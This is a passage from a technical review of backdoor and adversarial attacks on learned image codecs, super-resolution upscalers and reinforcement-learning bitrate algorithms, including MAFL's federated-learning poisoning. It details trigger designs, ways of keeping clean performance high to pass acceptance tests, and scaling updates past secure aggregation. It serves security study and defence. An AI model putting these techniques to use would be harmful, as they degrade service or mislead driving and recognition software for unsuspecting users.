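On ordinary images, the altered codec loses 0.23 dB of PSNR but uses 5% fewer bits. The training loss combines both effects in one number. At this quality setting λ is 0.0067, and a PSNR of 31.08 dB corresponds to an MSE of about 51 on the 0 to 255 scale. The unaltered codec's loss is therefore roughly 0.275 + 0.0067 × 51, or 0.615, compared with 0.618 for the altered codec. A buyer who compared the two would see a slightly different balance between size and quality rather than an obviously worse codec.

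The bit-rate trigger makes the compressed file about 33 times as large. Each image has 768 × 512 = 393,216 pixels, so the file grows from 108,000 bits (13.5 kB) at 0.2749 bpp to 3.56 million bits (445 kB) at 9.053 bpp. The PSNR is practically the same as the unaltered codec's, so the measurements show no visible loss.

The probability model is unchanged, so the extra bits must come from the encoder producing numbers to which the model assigns very low probabilities. The decoder still turns these numbers into much the same picture.

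The reconstruction trigger has the opposite effect, ruining the picture while making the file slightly smaller than normal. At a PSNR of 5 dB, a typical pixel is wrong by more than half the range from black to white. Viewers would notice immediately, but someone monitoring only file sizes would not.

### Whether the viewer's experience survives

The bit-rate attack preserves picture quality in every sense. The trigger is faint, ordinary images come out almost the same as they would without the backdoor, and triggered images look as good as untriggered ones. This would be an excellent result by the standards of the "QoE-aware" papers on classifiers.

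A viewer on a limited connection would notice the attack. If a video were sent as a series of such images at 24 frames a second, it would need 2.6 Mbps without the trigger and 85 Mbps with it. On a 10 Mbps connection, a four-second piece with the trigger would take 34 seconds to arrive, and playback would stall for most of that time. Real video codecs save bits by predicting frames from one another, and Yu and colleagues tested only still images, so these figures illustrate the problem but can't be used to estimate its size.

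A player that can switch between copies might avoid the stall by choosing one with a lower bitrate, but the picture would then get worse. *RoVISQ*, a study of attacks on learned video codecs by Chang, Javaheripi and colleagues, describes both outcomes, with buffering for services that do not adapt the bitrate and lower resolution for those that do. People who share the connection could also be affected, even if they are watching something without the trigger.

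This attack could raise session scores that count bitrate as picture quality. On a connection fast enough to prevent stalls, the triggered piece would score 85 points for its bitrate instead of 2.6, even though the picture would be the same.

The attack is also limited in practice because the trigger must be in the picture before it reaches the encoder. An attacker could upload video containing the trigger to a video-sharing site, which would raise the site's storage and delivery costs but would affect mainly the people who chose to watch it. To spoil someone else's film, the attacker would need access to it before encoding.

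Much of what people upload has also been compressed already. In later tests by the same group, saving triggered images as JPEGs at quality 90 cut one codec's average bitrate on them from 11.18 to 0.43 bpp, close to normal. The group then trained a version that withstands common image processing better.

### Pictures that mislead other software

A backdoored codec can also do harm while leaving both the file size and the picture nearly unchanged. Yu and colleagues trained an encoder so that a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel in a street scene, would label cars as road. They put the trigger only on the cars. They trained the encoder to compress both ordinary and triggered pictures well, with an added penalty when the segmentation model's output for the decoded picture differed from the attacker's target.

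They measured success pixel by pixel. Of the pixels that the segmentation model labelled "car" when the picture had no trigger, they counted the share that it labelled "road" when the trigger was present. These are the results for 500 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, at the codec's six quality settings:

| Quality setting | Car pixels read as road | MSE between normal and triggered output (× 10⁻⁵) |
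|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.4% | 10.8 |
| 2 | 81.0% | 11.4 |
| 3 | 82.0% | 7.7 |
| 4 | 66.6% | 5.6 |
| 5 | 64.9% | 4.2 |
| 6 | 58.4% | 3.2 |
| Mean | 71.5% | 7.2 |

The mean error of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a PSNR of about 41 dB, so the two decoded pictures are very similar overall. But an error confined to one area would be larger there than the average. If cars filled a tenth of the frame and contained all of the change, the PSNR within them would be about 31 dB. A viewer might see a difference when inspecting the bodywork closely, but probably not when watching moving traffic.

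The attack works less well at the highest quality settings. These settings use a larger λ, which penalizes distortion more heavily and probably leaves the encoder less room to alter the picture. The measured change is also smaller at these settings.

This attack leaves a human viewer's quality of experience intact, since playback does not stall, the file is about the usual size and the street looks normal. It harms whoever relies on the segmentation model, such as the operator of a driverless car. At the mean success rate of 71.5%, more than a quarter of the car pixels are still labelled as something other than road, and Yu and colleagues did not test whether a driving system would recognise a car from those pixels.

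In the encoder with four triggers, the car trigger succeeded on 78.2% of pixels, compared with 82.0% for an encoder trained only for that attack at the same quality setting. Another trigger turned vegetation into buildings on 95.3% of pixels. One codec can therefore contain several backdoors without each becoming much weaker.

The same technique could also protect people's privacy. Yu and colleagues trained an encoder to remove the features that face recognition software uses to identify people when a photograph contains the trigger, which someone could add before sharing the photograph. Recognition accuracy was over 90% for ordinary decoded photographs. For triggered ones it averaged 28%, although it was still 56% at the highest quality setting.

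### Other codecs, segmentation models and decoders

*Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments from two codecs to five. The new ones include STF, which is a transformer; CDC, which uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators; and HiFiC, which is trained to produce realistic detail at low bitrates. The table shows the original attack's results, averaged over each codec's quality settings. The HiFiC results use LPIPS, where a higher score means a worse match.

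| Codec | Rate with bit-rate trigger | Quality with reconstruction trigger |
|---|---|---|
| AE-Hyperprior | 6.21 bpp | 5.64 dB |
| Cheng-Anchor | 11.18 bpp | 6.18 dB |
| STF | 43.95 bpp | 5.94 dB |
| CDC | 30.08 bpp | 5.12 dB |
| HiFiC | 26.97 bpp | LPIPS 0.910 |

An uncompressed colour image normally takes 24 bits per pixel, so with the trigger present, three of the five codecs produced files larger than the uncompressed image. This makes the attack severe but easy to limit, because a service could send the original whenever the compressed file is larger.

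The follow-up also trained a new encoder with four triggers. On ordinary Kodak images, it scored 32.41 dB at 0.390 bpp, compared with 32.85 dB at 0.412 bpp for the unaltered codec. The bit-rate trigger raised the rate to 12.392 bpp, about 30 times the unaltered codec's. Both papers describe the codec as Cheng-Anchor at quality 3 but give different results for the unaltered version, so their figures are not directly comparable.

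The attack on segmentation depends heavily on what the attacker knows. The original attack succeeded on 94.6% of car pixels when the victim used the same segmentation model as the attacker had used in training. The 71.5% figure comes from a model with a different backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the picture. Success fell much further with a different type of model or with footage from another source. The researchers then trained a version meant to carry over better:

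| Segmentation model and test images | Original attack | Version trained to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as in training, Cityscapes | 94.6% | 99.0% |
| Different backbone, Cityscapes | 71.5% | 82.2% |
| Different type of model (PSPNet), Cityscapes | 27.7% | 55.0% |
| Different backbone, CamVid | 22.4% | 41.7% |
| Different backbone, KITTI | 17.7% | 44.4% |

CamVid and KITTI are other collections of street scenes. An attacker who supplies a codec without knowing which software will analyse the pictures should expect results closer to those at the bottom of the table. The bit-rate attack does not depend on that software, because the codec causes the harm by itself.

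In streaming, the service often controls the encoder, while the decoder is in a viewer's television or phone. Yu and colleagues therefore also tried altering only the decoder. This attack was weaker than altering the encoder. The reconstruction trigger lowered PSNR to 8.53 dB instead of 6.18 dB, and the car trigger succeeded on 61.2% of pixels instead of 94.6%. They suggest that the unaltered encoder weakens the trigger before it reaches the decoder. An altered decoder also cannot increase the bit rate, because the encoder has already fixed the size of the file.

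### Upscalers trained on poisoned pictures

An upscaler learns from pairs of images, a small one as input and a large one as the correct output. Unlike a codec's training data, these pairs include a separate correct output that an attacker can falsify. The attacker can publish the poisoned pairs and wait for someone to train on them.

Earlier attacks replaced the large picture with a completely different one. A person who looked through the pairs would see, for example, a small picture of a street matched with a large picture of something else. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *BadSR*, tried to make the false answers less conspicuous. They start with the proper large picture y and adjust it to resemble the attacker's picture y* in the features that a network calculates:

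$$\min_{y_p} \|f(y_p) - f(y^*)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|y_p - y\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

Here f extracts the features, and ε limits how far the poisoned image y_p may differ from the correct one. The low-resolution image carries a separate, faint trigger.

The researchers describe the poisoned large pictures as "almost identical" to the originals, but they measured a PSNR of only 28.97 dB and an SSIM of 0.69. That PSNR means a typical change of about 9 steps out of 255, and in Redgrave and Czajka's study people noticed noise limited to 8 steps in over 80% of images. The changes are still subtler than those of the earlier attack, which scored 5.25 dB and 0.10. It would take a viewing test to find out whether a person cleaning a training set would overlook the poisoned pictures.

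The backdoor had little effect on ordinary upscaling when 10% of the training pairs were poisoned. The table gives results for five upscalers on DIV2K, a standard set of high-quality photographs.

| Upscaler | PSNR, honest | PSNR, backdoored, no trigger | SSIM, honest | SSIM, backdoored, no trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDSR | 29.25 dB | 29.07 dB | 0.826 | 0.821 | 87.8% |
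| RCAN | 29.51 dB | 29.45 dB | 0.830 | 0.828 | 88.3% |
| ESRGAN | 28.66 dB | 28.61 dB | 0.815 | 0.814 | 87.9% |
| SwinIR | 30.05 dB | 29.98 dB | 0.862 | 0.861 | 80.9% |
| LIIF | 29.02 dB | 28.85 dB | 0.822 | 0.812 | 85.7% |

To measure the success rate, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise the attacker's picture in the output and counted each recognition as a success. The classifier was right only 92% of the time, and the researchers acknowledge that the upscaler does not reproduce the whole target picture. A success therefore means that the output contains recognisable traces of that picture. The researchers give no PSNR or viewer ratings for triggered outputs, so the study does not establish how they would look to an audience.

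BadSR also tested image classifiers on the upscaled pictures. They misclassified 67% to 79% of the triggered pictures, compared with roughly 10% of ordinary pictures from an upscaler without a backdoor. Even without the trigger, the backdoored upscalers lowered classification accuracy by 1.4 to 4.3 percentage points. The largest losses came with ESRGAN, whose PSNR on DIV2K had fallen by only 0.05 dB. The classifiers used a different dataset, but the comparison suggests that a tiny loss of PSNR can accompany a larger loss of accuracy in software that relies on the pictures.

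In *BadRefSR*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked upscalers that take textures from a second, detailed reference picture. They put the trigger in the reference picture. Users are unlikely to notice it there, since they see only the enlarged result and have little reason to inspect the reference. When the trigger is present, the upscaler is meant to output one fixed picture chosen by the attacker instead of the enlarged image.

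They tried six existing triggers on two upscalers, MASA-SR and TTSR, with 20% of the training data poisoned. The table shows some of the PSNR results on CUFED5, a set of everyday photographs. In the last two columns, the score without the trigger compares the output with the true picture, and the score with the trigger compares it with the attacker's picture.

| Upscaler and trigger | Honest, no trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
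|---|---|---|---|
| MASA-SR, photo filter | 25.85 dB | 25.02 dB | 30.76 dB |
| MASA-SR, slight warping (WaNet) | 25.85 dB | 24.81 dB | 29.96 dB |
| MASA-SR, white square | 25.85 dB | 24.69 dB | 22.40 dB |
| MASA-SR, colour shift | 25.85 dB | 23.28 dB | 9.35 dB |
| TTSR, photo filter | 25.65 dB | 23.71 dB | 13.06 dB |
| TTSR, slight warping (WaNet) | 25.65 dB | 23.77 dB | 14.80 dB |

The score of 30.76 dB with the trigger measures how closely the output matches the attacker's picture, not how well the network enlarged the user's image. It means that the attack worked, and an audience would see a clear image of the wrong thing. The output can match the attacker's picture more closely than an ordinary output matches the true image, probably because the network has to memorise only one picture.

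Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the triggers compromised the upscalers, but their results support this only for MASA-SR. On TTSR, the output's match to the attacker's picture never exceeded about 16 dB with any trigger on any of the three test sets. Yang and colleagues suggest that the colour shift failed on MASA-SR because its training already varies the colours of pictures at random.

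Quality on inputs without the trigger also fell more than in BadSR. Using the photo filter as the trigger lowered MASA-SR's score by 0.8 dB on everyday photographs, and every trigger lowered TTSR's score by at least 1.7 dB. On drawings from Japanese comics, the warping trigger reduced MASA-SR's score on such inputs from 29.10 to 15.38 dB. A buyer who had a model without a backdoor for comparison could notice losses of that size without knowing about the trigger.

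### Attacks that leave the networks unchanged

An attacker can cause similar harm without planting a backdoor. Chang and colleagues made adversarial examples for unaltered learned video codecs. One version of the attack lowers picture quality at the same bit rate, another raises the bit rate at the same quality, and a third lowers quality and raises the bit rate.

The bandwidth attack, computed separately for each video, increased the number of bits by up to 2.37 times while lowering PSNR by only 0.01 dB. A pattern prepared in advance, which an attacker could add to any live stream, increased the number of bits by up to 1.61 times and lowered PSNR by at most 0.55 dB.

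The backdoor in Yu and colleagues' first encoder with several triggers raised the rate 33-fold. It also needed a fainter change, typically little more than one step out of 255, whereas Chang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 10 steps. The comparison is loose, because one study used photographs and the other video. But a large difference is unsurprising, because Yu and colleagues trained the codec to respond to the triggers, while Chang and colleagues had to exploit weaknesses it already had.

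Switching to a conventional codec may not stop this attack, because the prepared pattern also raised the bit rate by 65% for H.264 and 78% for H.265. But plain random noise raised the rates by 46% and 62% respectively, so much of the increase was not specific to the attack.

Chang and colleagues also asked 55 volunteers to rate the noise in video clips from 1 (no visible noise) to 5 (bad enough that they would probably abandon the service). The volunteers gave the original clips a 1 in 82% of responses. They gave clips from the quality attack a 4 or 5 in 79% of responses, and clips from the combined attack a 5 in 61%. They saw no clips from the bandwidth attack, whose effect would have been hard to show in such a test because it barely changes the picture and does its harm by delaying the video.

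In *On the Robustness of Neural-Enhanced Video Streaming against Adversarial Attacks*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied a system in which the sender shrinks a video and compresses it with a conventional codec, and the receiver enlarges it with a neural upscaler. Their attack, "codec hijacking", combines a faint change to the small frames with malicious encoding settings, which control how many bits each part of the frame receives. The codec smooths away most of the change under normal settings, so the enlarged video looks fine. The malicious settings preserve the change, and the upscaler turns it into blur and false wavy patterns, while the compressed video stays within its size limit.

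Zhou and colleagues call the codec the "trigger", and the attack resembles a backdoor in that the altered frames seem harmless until a particular condition appears. But the attack doesn't change any network's weights. It made downstream software for tracking objects and estimating people's poses fail more than 75% of the time, even though the upscaler was unmodified. Inspecting that upscaler would not reveal a backdoor, because the attacker controls only the video and how it is encoded.

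## Backdoors in the choice of bitrate

An adaptive bitrate (ABR) algorithm only decides which copy of each piece of video the player requests. A backdoor in one can stall playback or make the quality jump up and down without changing any file or picture, as a backdoor in a codec or upscaler would. The main published example is MAFL, which Zhang and Huang presented at the AAAI conference in 2024. It is meant to give one chosen client (a viewer's player) poor service with almost no noticeable effect on the others.

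### What a bitrate algorithm learns

Neural ABR algorithms are usually trained by reinforcement learning. The network tries an action and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its weights to increase long-run reward. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy.

MAFL borrows its design from *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017). Before each choice, the neural network receives the speeds and download times of recent pieces, the size of the next piece at every available bitrate, the seconds of video in the buffer, the number of pieces left, and the last bitrate chosen. It outputs a probability for each bitrate. The reward is the usual session score, which balances bitrate, rebuffering and changes in quality. *ReForge* (2026), a system for revising ABR algorithms with a language model, still balances the same three things.

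Suppose a player has 5 seconds of video in its buffer, the connection runs at 2 Mbps, and each piece of video lasts 4 seconds. At 3 Mbps, the next piece contains 12 megabits and takes 6 seconds to arrive, so playback stalls for 1 second. At 1.5 Mbps, it arrives in 3 seconds, without a stall. One version of Pensieve's reward adds the bitrate in Mbps and subtracts 4.3 points per second of stalling. Ignoring changes in quality, the higher bitrate scores 3 − 4.3 = −1.3 points and the lower one scores 1.5. The choice also affects the next decision, because the buffer then holds 4 seconds of video at the higher bitrate and 6 at the lower one.

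Pensieve trains in a simulator that replays recordings of real connections and can run through 100 hours of downloads in 10 minutes. The network takes no images as input, so a trigger for such a network has to be a pattern in measurements of the connection and the player.

### Training across many players

A simulator needs recordings of viewers' connections, which they may not want to share. Federated learning avoids this problem by leaving the data on each device. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) simulated it in *Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Bitrate Adaptation for Dynamic Adaptive Streaming over HTTP*, with 100 clients on broadband and 4G connections. In each round, a few randomly chosen clients trained the shared model on their own connections.

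After 500 rounds, the best version had an average reward of 0.885 on 800 test recordings, compared with 0.742 for BOLA, a well-known rule based on the buffer level. Vo and colleagues did not compare their model with one trained centrally on the same data, so it is unknown how much keeping the data private reduces the reward.

Zhang and Huang call this a popular way to train ABR algorithms, but the study they cite for its performance is about mobile video calls. Neither they nor Vo and colleagues name a streaming service that trains its players this way, so MAFL attacks a system that is plausible but not known to be in use.

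### What MAFL optimises

Zhang and Huang write the attacker's problem as a minimisation with a limit. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$\min_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[R(\pi')] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}[R(\pi_g)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}[R(\pi')] < \epsilon$$

Here π_g is the honest shared policy, π′ is the poisoned one, R is the reward and ε is the tolerance. The attacker wants to minimize the target's expected reward, provided the other clients lose less than ε. If the honest policy gave the others 22 points and ε were 0.5, the poisoned policy would have to give them more than 21.5.

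The limit applies to the other clients' average, so one of them could lose much more than ε if the rest lost less. It also applies to the total score, so a higher bitrate can make up for extra rebuffering. Zhang and Huang do not state a value for ε.

The attack has two stages. In the model generation stage, the attacker takes the finished shared model and trains it further in a simulation of the target's network. This training pushes the model away from choices that would serve the target well, but also penalises it for departing from the shared model. As in ATTEQ-NN, the two goals are combined in a weighted sum, so the training does not enforce ε directly. To protect the other clients, the attacker changes the model's behaviour mainly in situations typical of the target's network.

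A bitrate model is harder to backdoor than an image classifier because each of its choices affects the conditions for the next. A poor choice drains the buffer and puts the player in a situation that the model's training may not have covered. Zhang and Huang therefore let the malicious model make its own choices in the simulation and correct it as it goes.

The model replacement stage puts the result into the shared model. In a plain average of 20 models, each counts for 5%, so an ordinary submission would have little effect. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that one participant can overcome this dilution by scaling up its update. In tests on image classification and word prediction, a single attacker chosen for a single round could give the shared model a backdoor that worked every time.

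### What the attacker must know

MAFL depends on secure aggregation to hide its update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already pointed out that this privacy measure helps an attacker, because the server cannot spot an abnormal update or trace it to a participant.

A server can still limit the size of updates it cannot see. *RoFL* (2021) describes a system in which each participant supplies a cryptographic proof that its update is below a set size, and the server rejects the update if the proof fails. Such a limit directly addresses MAFL's replacement stage, which relies on an exaggerated update, but Zhang and Huang did not test their attack against one. Size limits are not a complete defense, because *XMAM* (2022) and *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) both describe backdoors that enter a shared model without a conspicuously large update.

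MAFL's attacker must also know what the target's network is like. Zhang and Huang summarise the network by its highest bandwidth, its lowest bandwidth, and how often the bandwidth changes. An attacker could estimate these for a typical mobile connection without spying on anyone. But they also write that the malicious model in their experiment can access the target's dataset, which would give it far more information. It is unclear how well the attack would work with the summary alone.

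### The simulation with 20 participants

Zhang and Huang tested MAFL in a simulated player with 20 participants: one target, one malicious client and 18 others. The video was available at 13 bitrates from 0.235 to 40 Mbps. In one case, the target used recordings of cellular connections and the other clients used broadband. In another, everyone had a cellular connection, but only the target was travelling by car.

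The table shows averages before and after the attack. The QoE column uses the session score, and its figures after the attack are for the malicious model before it entered the shared model.

| Clients | QoE | Bitrate (Mbps) | Rebuffering (seconds per minute) | Penalty for quality changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband, other clients | 22.06 → 21.80 | 25.69 → 25.73 | 1.92 → 2.28 | 2.24 → 2.29 |
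| Cellular target | −0.22 → −4.59 | 1.42 → 1.48 | 1.27 → 7.81 | – |
| All-cellular case, other clients | 0.96 → 0.95 | 1.31 → 1.34 | 1.30 → 1.33 | 0.26 → 0.29 |
| All-cellular case, target in car | 1.01 → 0.69 | 1.49 → 1.51 | 3.08 → 6.34 | 0.25 → 0.39 |

Rebuffering rose about sixfold for the cellular target, so a ten-minute video that used to stall for 13 seconds in total would now stall for 78. For the target in the car, rebuffering about doubled.

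The target's average bitrate hardly changed in either case, so the poisoned model was not simply choosing higher bitrates throughout. Badly timed choices can make playback stall without changing the average. Suppose a player has 4 seconds of video in its buffer and downloads four 4-second pieces, the first two at a connection speed of 1 Mbps and the last two at 2 Mbps. If it requests bitrates of 1, 1, 2 and 2 Mbps, every piece arrives just in time. If it requests 2, 2, 1 and 1 Mbps, the first two pieces take 8 seconds each to download and playback stalls for a total of 8 seconds. Both sequences average 1.5 Mbps.

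The QoE losses in the two cases are not comparable because the figures imply different penalties for rebuffering. In the broadband and cellular case, subtracting the other parts of the score shows that each second of rebuffering per minute lowered the score by about 0.72 points, compared with about 0.07 in the all-cellular case. With the heavier penalty, the target in the car would have lost about 2.5 points instead of 0.32. The rebuffering figures are therefore a better measure of the harm than the QoE scores.

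### How much the other clients lose

Zhang and Huang describe the negative effect on other clients as minimal. Their QoE score supports this, since the broadband clients lost only 0.26 points, or 1.2%.

But those clients' rebuffering rose 19%, from 1.92 to 2.28 seconds per minute, which adds 43 seconds of waiting over a two-hour film. The score hardly moves because bitrate contributes nearly 26 points to a broadband client's score, while stalls subtract only a fraction of a point. A viewer already watching at 25 Mbps might well care more about the stalls.

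Together, the 18 broadband clients had about 6.5 more seconds of rebuffering per minute of viewing, about the same as the target's own increase. Roughly half of the extra rebuffering therefore fell on clients the attack was supposed to spare.

The all-cellular case is better evidence for Zhang and Huang's claim. Rebuffering for the other 18 clients rose by an average of only 0.03 seconds per minute, or about half a second in total, while the target's rose by 3.3 seconds. This is a little surprising, because the target's network resembled the others more closely and the attacker had more trouble telling them apart. Zhang and Huang give no margins of error for these averages, so a change as small as 0.03 seconds may be due to chance.

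Both cases also contain only one client with the target's kind of connection. In a real service, every client would receive the same poisoned model, and many of them might watch over cellular networks or in cars. MAFL targets a set of network conditions, so it singles out a person only if nobody else has similar conditions. An attack meant for one commuter could also affect everyone else streaming on the same motorway.

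The simulation also does not show how long the backdoor would last. Zhang and Huang attack a model that has stopped improving, but a service might keep training it. The target would then send updates based on its own poor sessions, which should push the model back towards good choices. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that their backdoors lasted for many rounds, but they did not test a bitrate algorithm.

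### Whether a network condition counts as a trigger

In MAFL, the poisoned model responds badly while the target watches a video over an ordinary connection, which the player measures correctly. Some definitions of a backdoor would exclude this. *PNAct* (2025), a paper on backdoors in reinforcement learning, describes an attacker who activates the backdoor by altering the model's input or modifying the environment. MAFL's attacker does neither once the poisoned model is in place.

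A broader definition dates from the early work on federated learning. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call a backdoor "semantic" if it responds to unmodified inputs, as when a classifier labels every purple car as a bird. The attacker can choose a feature that occurs naturally, such as the colour of a car or, in bitrate selection, a cellular connection. The attacker can also choose one that appears only with their help, such as an unusual hat.

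Other work on reinforcement learning has also moved away from edited inputs. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021) uses triggers within the normal range of inputs and suggests that they would be harder to detect. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) attacks a driving system with a trigger made of other vehicles' movements, so a camera or sensor records the scene accurately. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes triggers that appear in a single step from those that unfold over several. MAFL's trigger is the multi-step kind, because the network sees connection speeds for several pieces of video at once.

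MAFL therefore fits the definition of a backdoor as hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, but it is a weak example in that it is less likely to stay dormant. A buyer's tests will almost never include a secret sticker or pixel pattern by accident, whereas a cellular connection is an obvious thing to test. A target who always watches over a cellular network will also trigger the backdoor every time, so they never see the model behave well and can't distinguish the backdoor from a bad player.

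Poor performance on one type of network is common in honestly trained models too. *SABR* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that most learned ABR methods train on limited sets of network recordings and do badly on unfamiliar networks. In MAFL's own broadband and cellular case, the honest model already scored below zero for the cellular client. An engineer who found the problem could easily blame the training data, so the attacker has an innocent explanation that a trigger such as a white square in a photograph would not provide.

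### Stealth as a limit on lost reward

MAFL's tolerance ε is one way to define stealth for a policy. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal one. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of decisions, with a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for which state comes next. In bitrate selection, the state would include the buffer level and recent speeds, and the action would be the next bitrate.

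Under their definition, a backdoor is stealthy if it meets two conditions. The policy must be nearly as good as the best one when the trigger is absent:

$$V(\pi^\dagger) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\, V^*$$

V(π†) is the backdoored policy's expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less, and V* is the highest achievable. The trigger must also be small:

$$|P'(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)| \le d$$

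P is the normal probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and P′ is the probability while the attacker interferes. The attacker changes how the environment responds to actions, for example by altering how a network routes traffic, but does not tamper with the policy's observations.

Wei and colleagues tested this on a robot moving through a 6-by-6 grid with targets and traps. Normally the robot moves in the chosen direction 80% of the time and slips sideways otherwise. The attacker can make it slip more often or never. With ε at 0.2, the backdoored policy scored 13.49 without the trigger and 1.27 with it.

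With ε at 0, the policy had to be optimal without the trigger, yet it still fell to 7.67 when the trigger was active. Some of the damage at either setting comes from the harder conditions, since a robot on a more slippery floor would do worse even without a backdoor. The difference between 7.67 and 1.27 better measures what the attacker gains by being allowed to give up a fifth of normal performance.

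The trigger in this test was larger than the paper states. Wei and colleagues give d as 0.2, but the most slippery setting reduces the chance of an intended move from 80% to 40%, which is a change of 0.4 by their definition. A robot that misses its intended cell most of the time might attract attention.

MAFL fits this definition only in part. On the other clients' networks, the poisoned model scores about 1% lower than the honest model in both cases, well within a tolerance of 20%, but on the target's network it is far from the best available policy. The attacker also does not interfere with anyone's connection, so there is no small disturbance for d to measure. MAFL's stealth depends on which networks the service tests, and an average over all clients can hide the target's low score.

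The choice between a percentage and a fixed number of points also matters for bitrate scores, which can be negative. If the best possible score were −0.22, 80% of it would be −0.176, which is higher, so no policy could meet the condition. MAFL's fixed tolerance avoids this problem but depends on the scale. A loss of 0.26 points was 1.2% for the broadband clients and would have been 27% for the other clients in the all-cellular case.

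### Backdoors in other learned policies

There is more research on reinforcement-learning backdoors outside streaming, and most of it uses a deliberate trigger. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) found that earlier attacks relied on rewards far outside the normal range and failed when the training system limited rewards to a realistic range. The paper's own attack stayed within those limits and succeeded 100% of the time in several environments, with little effect on normal performance, so checking that rewards are plausible helps but is not sufficient.

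An attacker can plant a backdoor without taking part in training. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) planted one backdoor through a compromised software component and another, InfrectroRL, by editing the weights of a trained model. A streaming company that downloaded a trained ABR model, or the software to train one, could be exposed in the same ways even if it did not use federated learning.

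They tested both attacks on six Atari games and compared them with earlier attacks. The results show why an attack's success rate can mislead when decisions are made in sequence. In Space Invaders, an older attack called TrojDRL made the player choose the attacker's move only 27% of the time, while InfrectroRL did so 100% of the time, yet the player's score fell by about 73% under both. A few bad moves at the wrong moments can do as much damage as constant bad moves, and the same is probably true of bitrates. Zhang and Huang were therefore sensible to report rebuffering and QoE instead of a success rate.

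Stealth varied much more than in MAFL. InfrectroRL kept all of the game-playing agent's normal performance in three games but only 85% in Qbert, and the attack through a software component kept 76% in Seaquest. A buyer who knew the agent's usual score would probably notice the 24% drop in Seaquest.

Vyas and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much reward InfrectroRL can cost when its trigger is absent:

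$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi_b)| \le 2 r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{B}{\sigma(1-\gamma)}\right]$$

J is the expected total reward, π is the original policy and π_b is the backdoored one. r_max is the largest reward for one step, and γ sets how much future rewards count. δ measures how much the edit changes the situations the policy encounters, B reflects the size of the weights the edit disables, and σ is the amount of randomness in the policy's actions.

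The measured losses are better evidence of stealth than the theorem, because its limit is often too loose to be useful. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.99, as in Pensieve, no two policies can differ by more than 100 points. The last term of the formula is already 200 × B/σ, so the limit can be informative only if B is less than half of σ. The proof also assumes a network with one hidden layer and actions on a continuous scale, while an Atari player or an ABR algorithm chooses from a short list of actions.

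The closest parallel to bitrate selection is in mobile networks. In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) studied controllers that manage radio connections using measurements such as bitrate, error rate and signal strength. The attacker activates the backdoor by feeding the controller false measurements, which cause it to degrade the service. The proposed defence removes unusual patterns from the measurements before they reach the controller. It worked fully when the trigger lay outside normal variation. When the false data imitated ordinary poor reception, the defence recovered at most 22% of the lost performance for three of the four attacks, although a more flexible detector could still recognise the false data.

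MAFL is harder for this kind of filter to handle because its measurements are true. A filter that raised the measured speed of a slow cellular connection would make an ABR algorithm without a backdoor request pieces too large for the connection.

Most of this evidence comes from games and other simplified settings, as *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) points out. That study tested printed triggers on a real wheeled robot. Nobody appears to have run a comparable test for streaming, with a backdoored ABR algorithm on real video players and real viewers.

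### Work since MAFL

Zhang and Huang left defences for future work. A limited search of the literature up to late 2026 found no later attack that poisons an ABR algorithm and no defence designed to stop one.

*Robustifying Neural Adaptive Bitrate Algorithms Against Noisy and Adversarial Network Conditions* (2025), a Princeton student thesis, examines the effect of disturbing the measurements that Pensieve receives, which is closer to an adversarial example than to a backdoor. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with poisoned updates, but its attacker tries to shift the shared policy as far as possible, while MAFL's attacker wants the policy to stay almost the same for most clients. A defence that stops the larger shift might therefore not stop MAFL.

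*CCLab* (2026) generates difficult network conditions to test congestion controllers, the software that decides how fast a computer sends data. Bandwidth patterns designed to cause trouble reduced the performance of two learned controllers by 7% and 12%, and of four conventional ones by 17% to 30%. Training on such patterns also made a learned controller more robust. A similar search might find the conditions in which a poisoned ABR algorithm fails, without the tester having to guess which viewers the attacker targeted. The tester would still need an unpoisoned model for comparison, since video will stall on a bad enough connection with any algorithm.

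## Why standard accuracy checks miss these backdoors

A company that buys a neural network usually tests it on held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in training. It works out an average score, such as clean accuracy, PSNR or a session score, and accepts the network if the score is high enough. The argument that a backdoored network will pass this check has four premises:

1. The test data do not contain the trigger.
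2. Clean performance stays within the tolerance that the buyer accepts.
3. Honestly trained networks differ from one another by as much, so the buyer cannot tighten the tolerance to zero.
4. If the trigger does turn up in the tests, it affects so few of them that the average hides the harm.

All four of these can hold for a backdoor triggered by a bright white square, so none requires a natural-looking trigger. Any backdoor needs to keep performance on clean inputs high to be effective, and in a streaming network this is also most of what preserving ordinary service quality means. A natural-looking trigger helps the attacker separately, by getting past people who look at the inputs.

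### The test data do not contain the trigger

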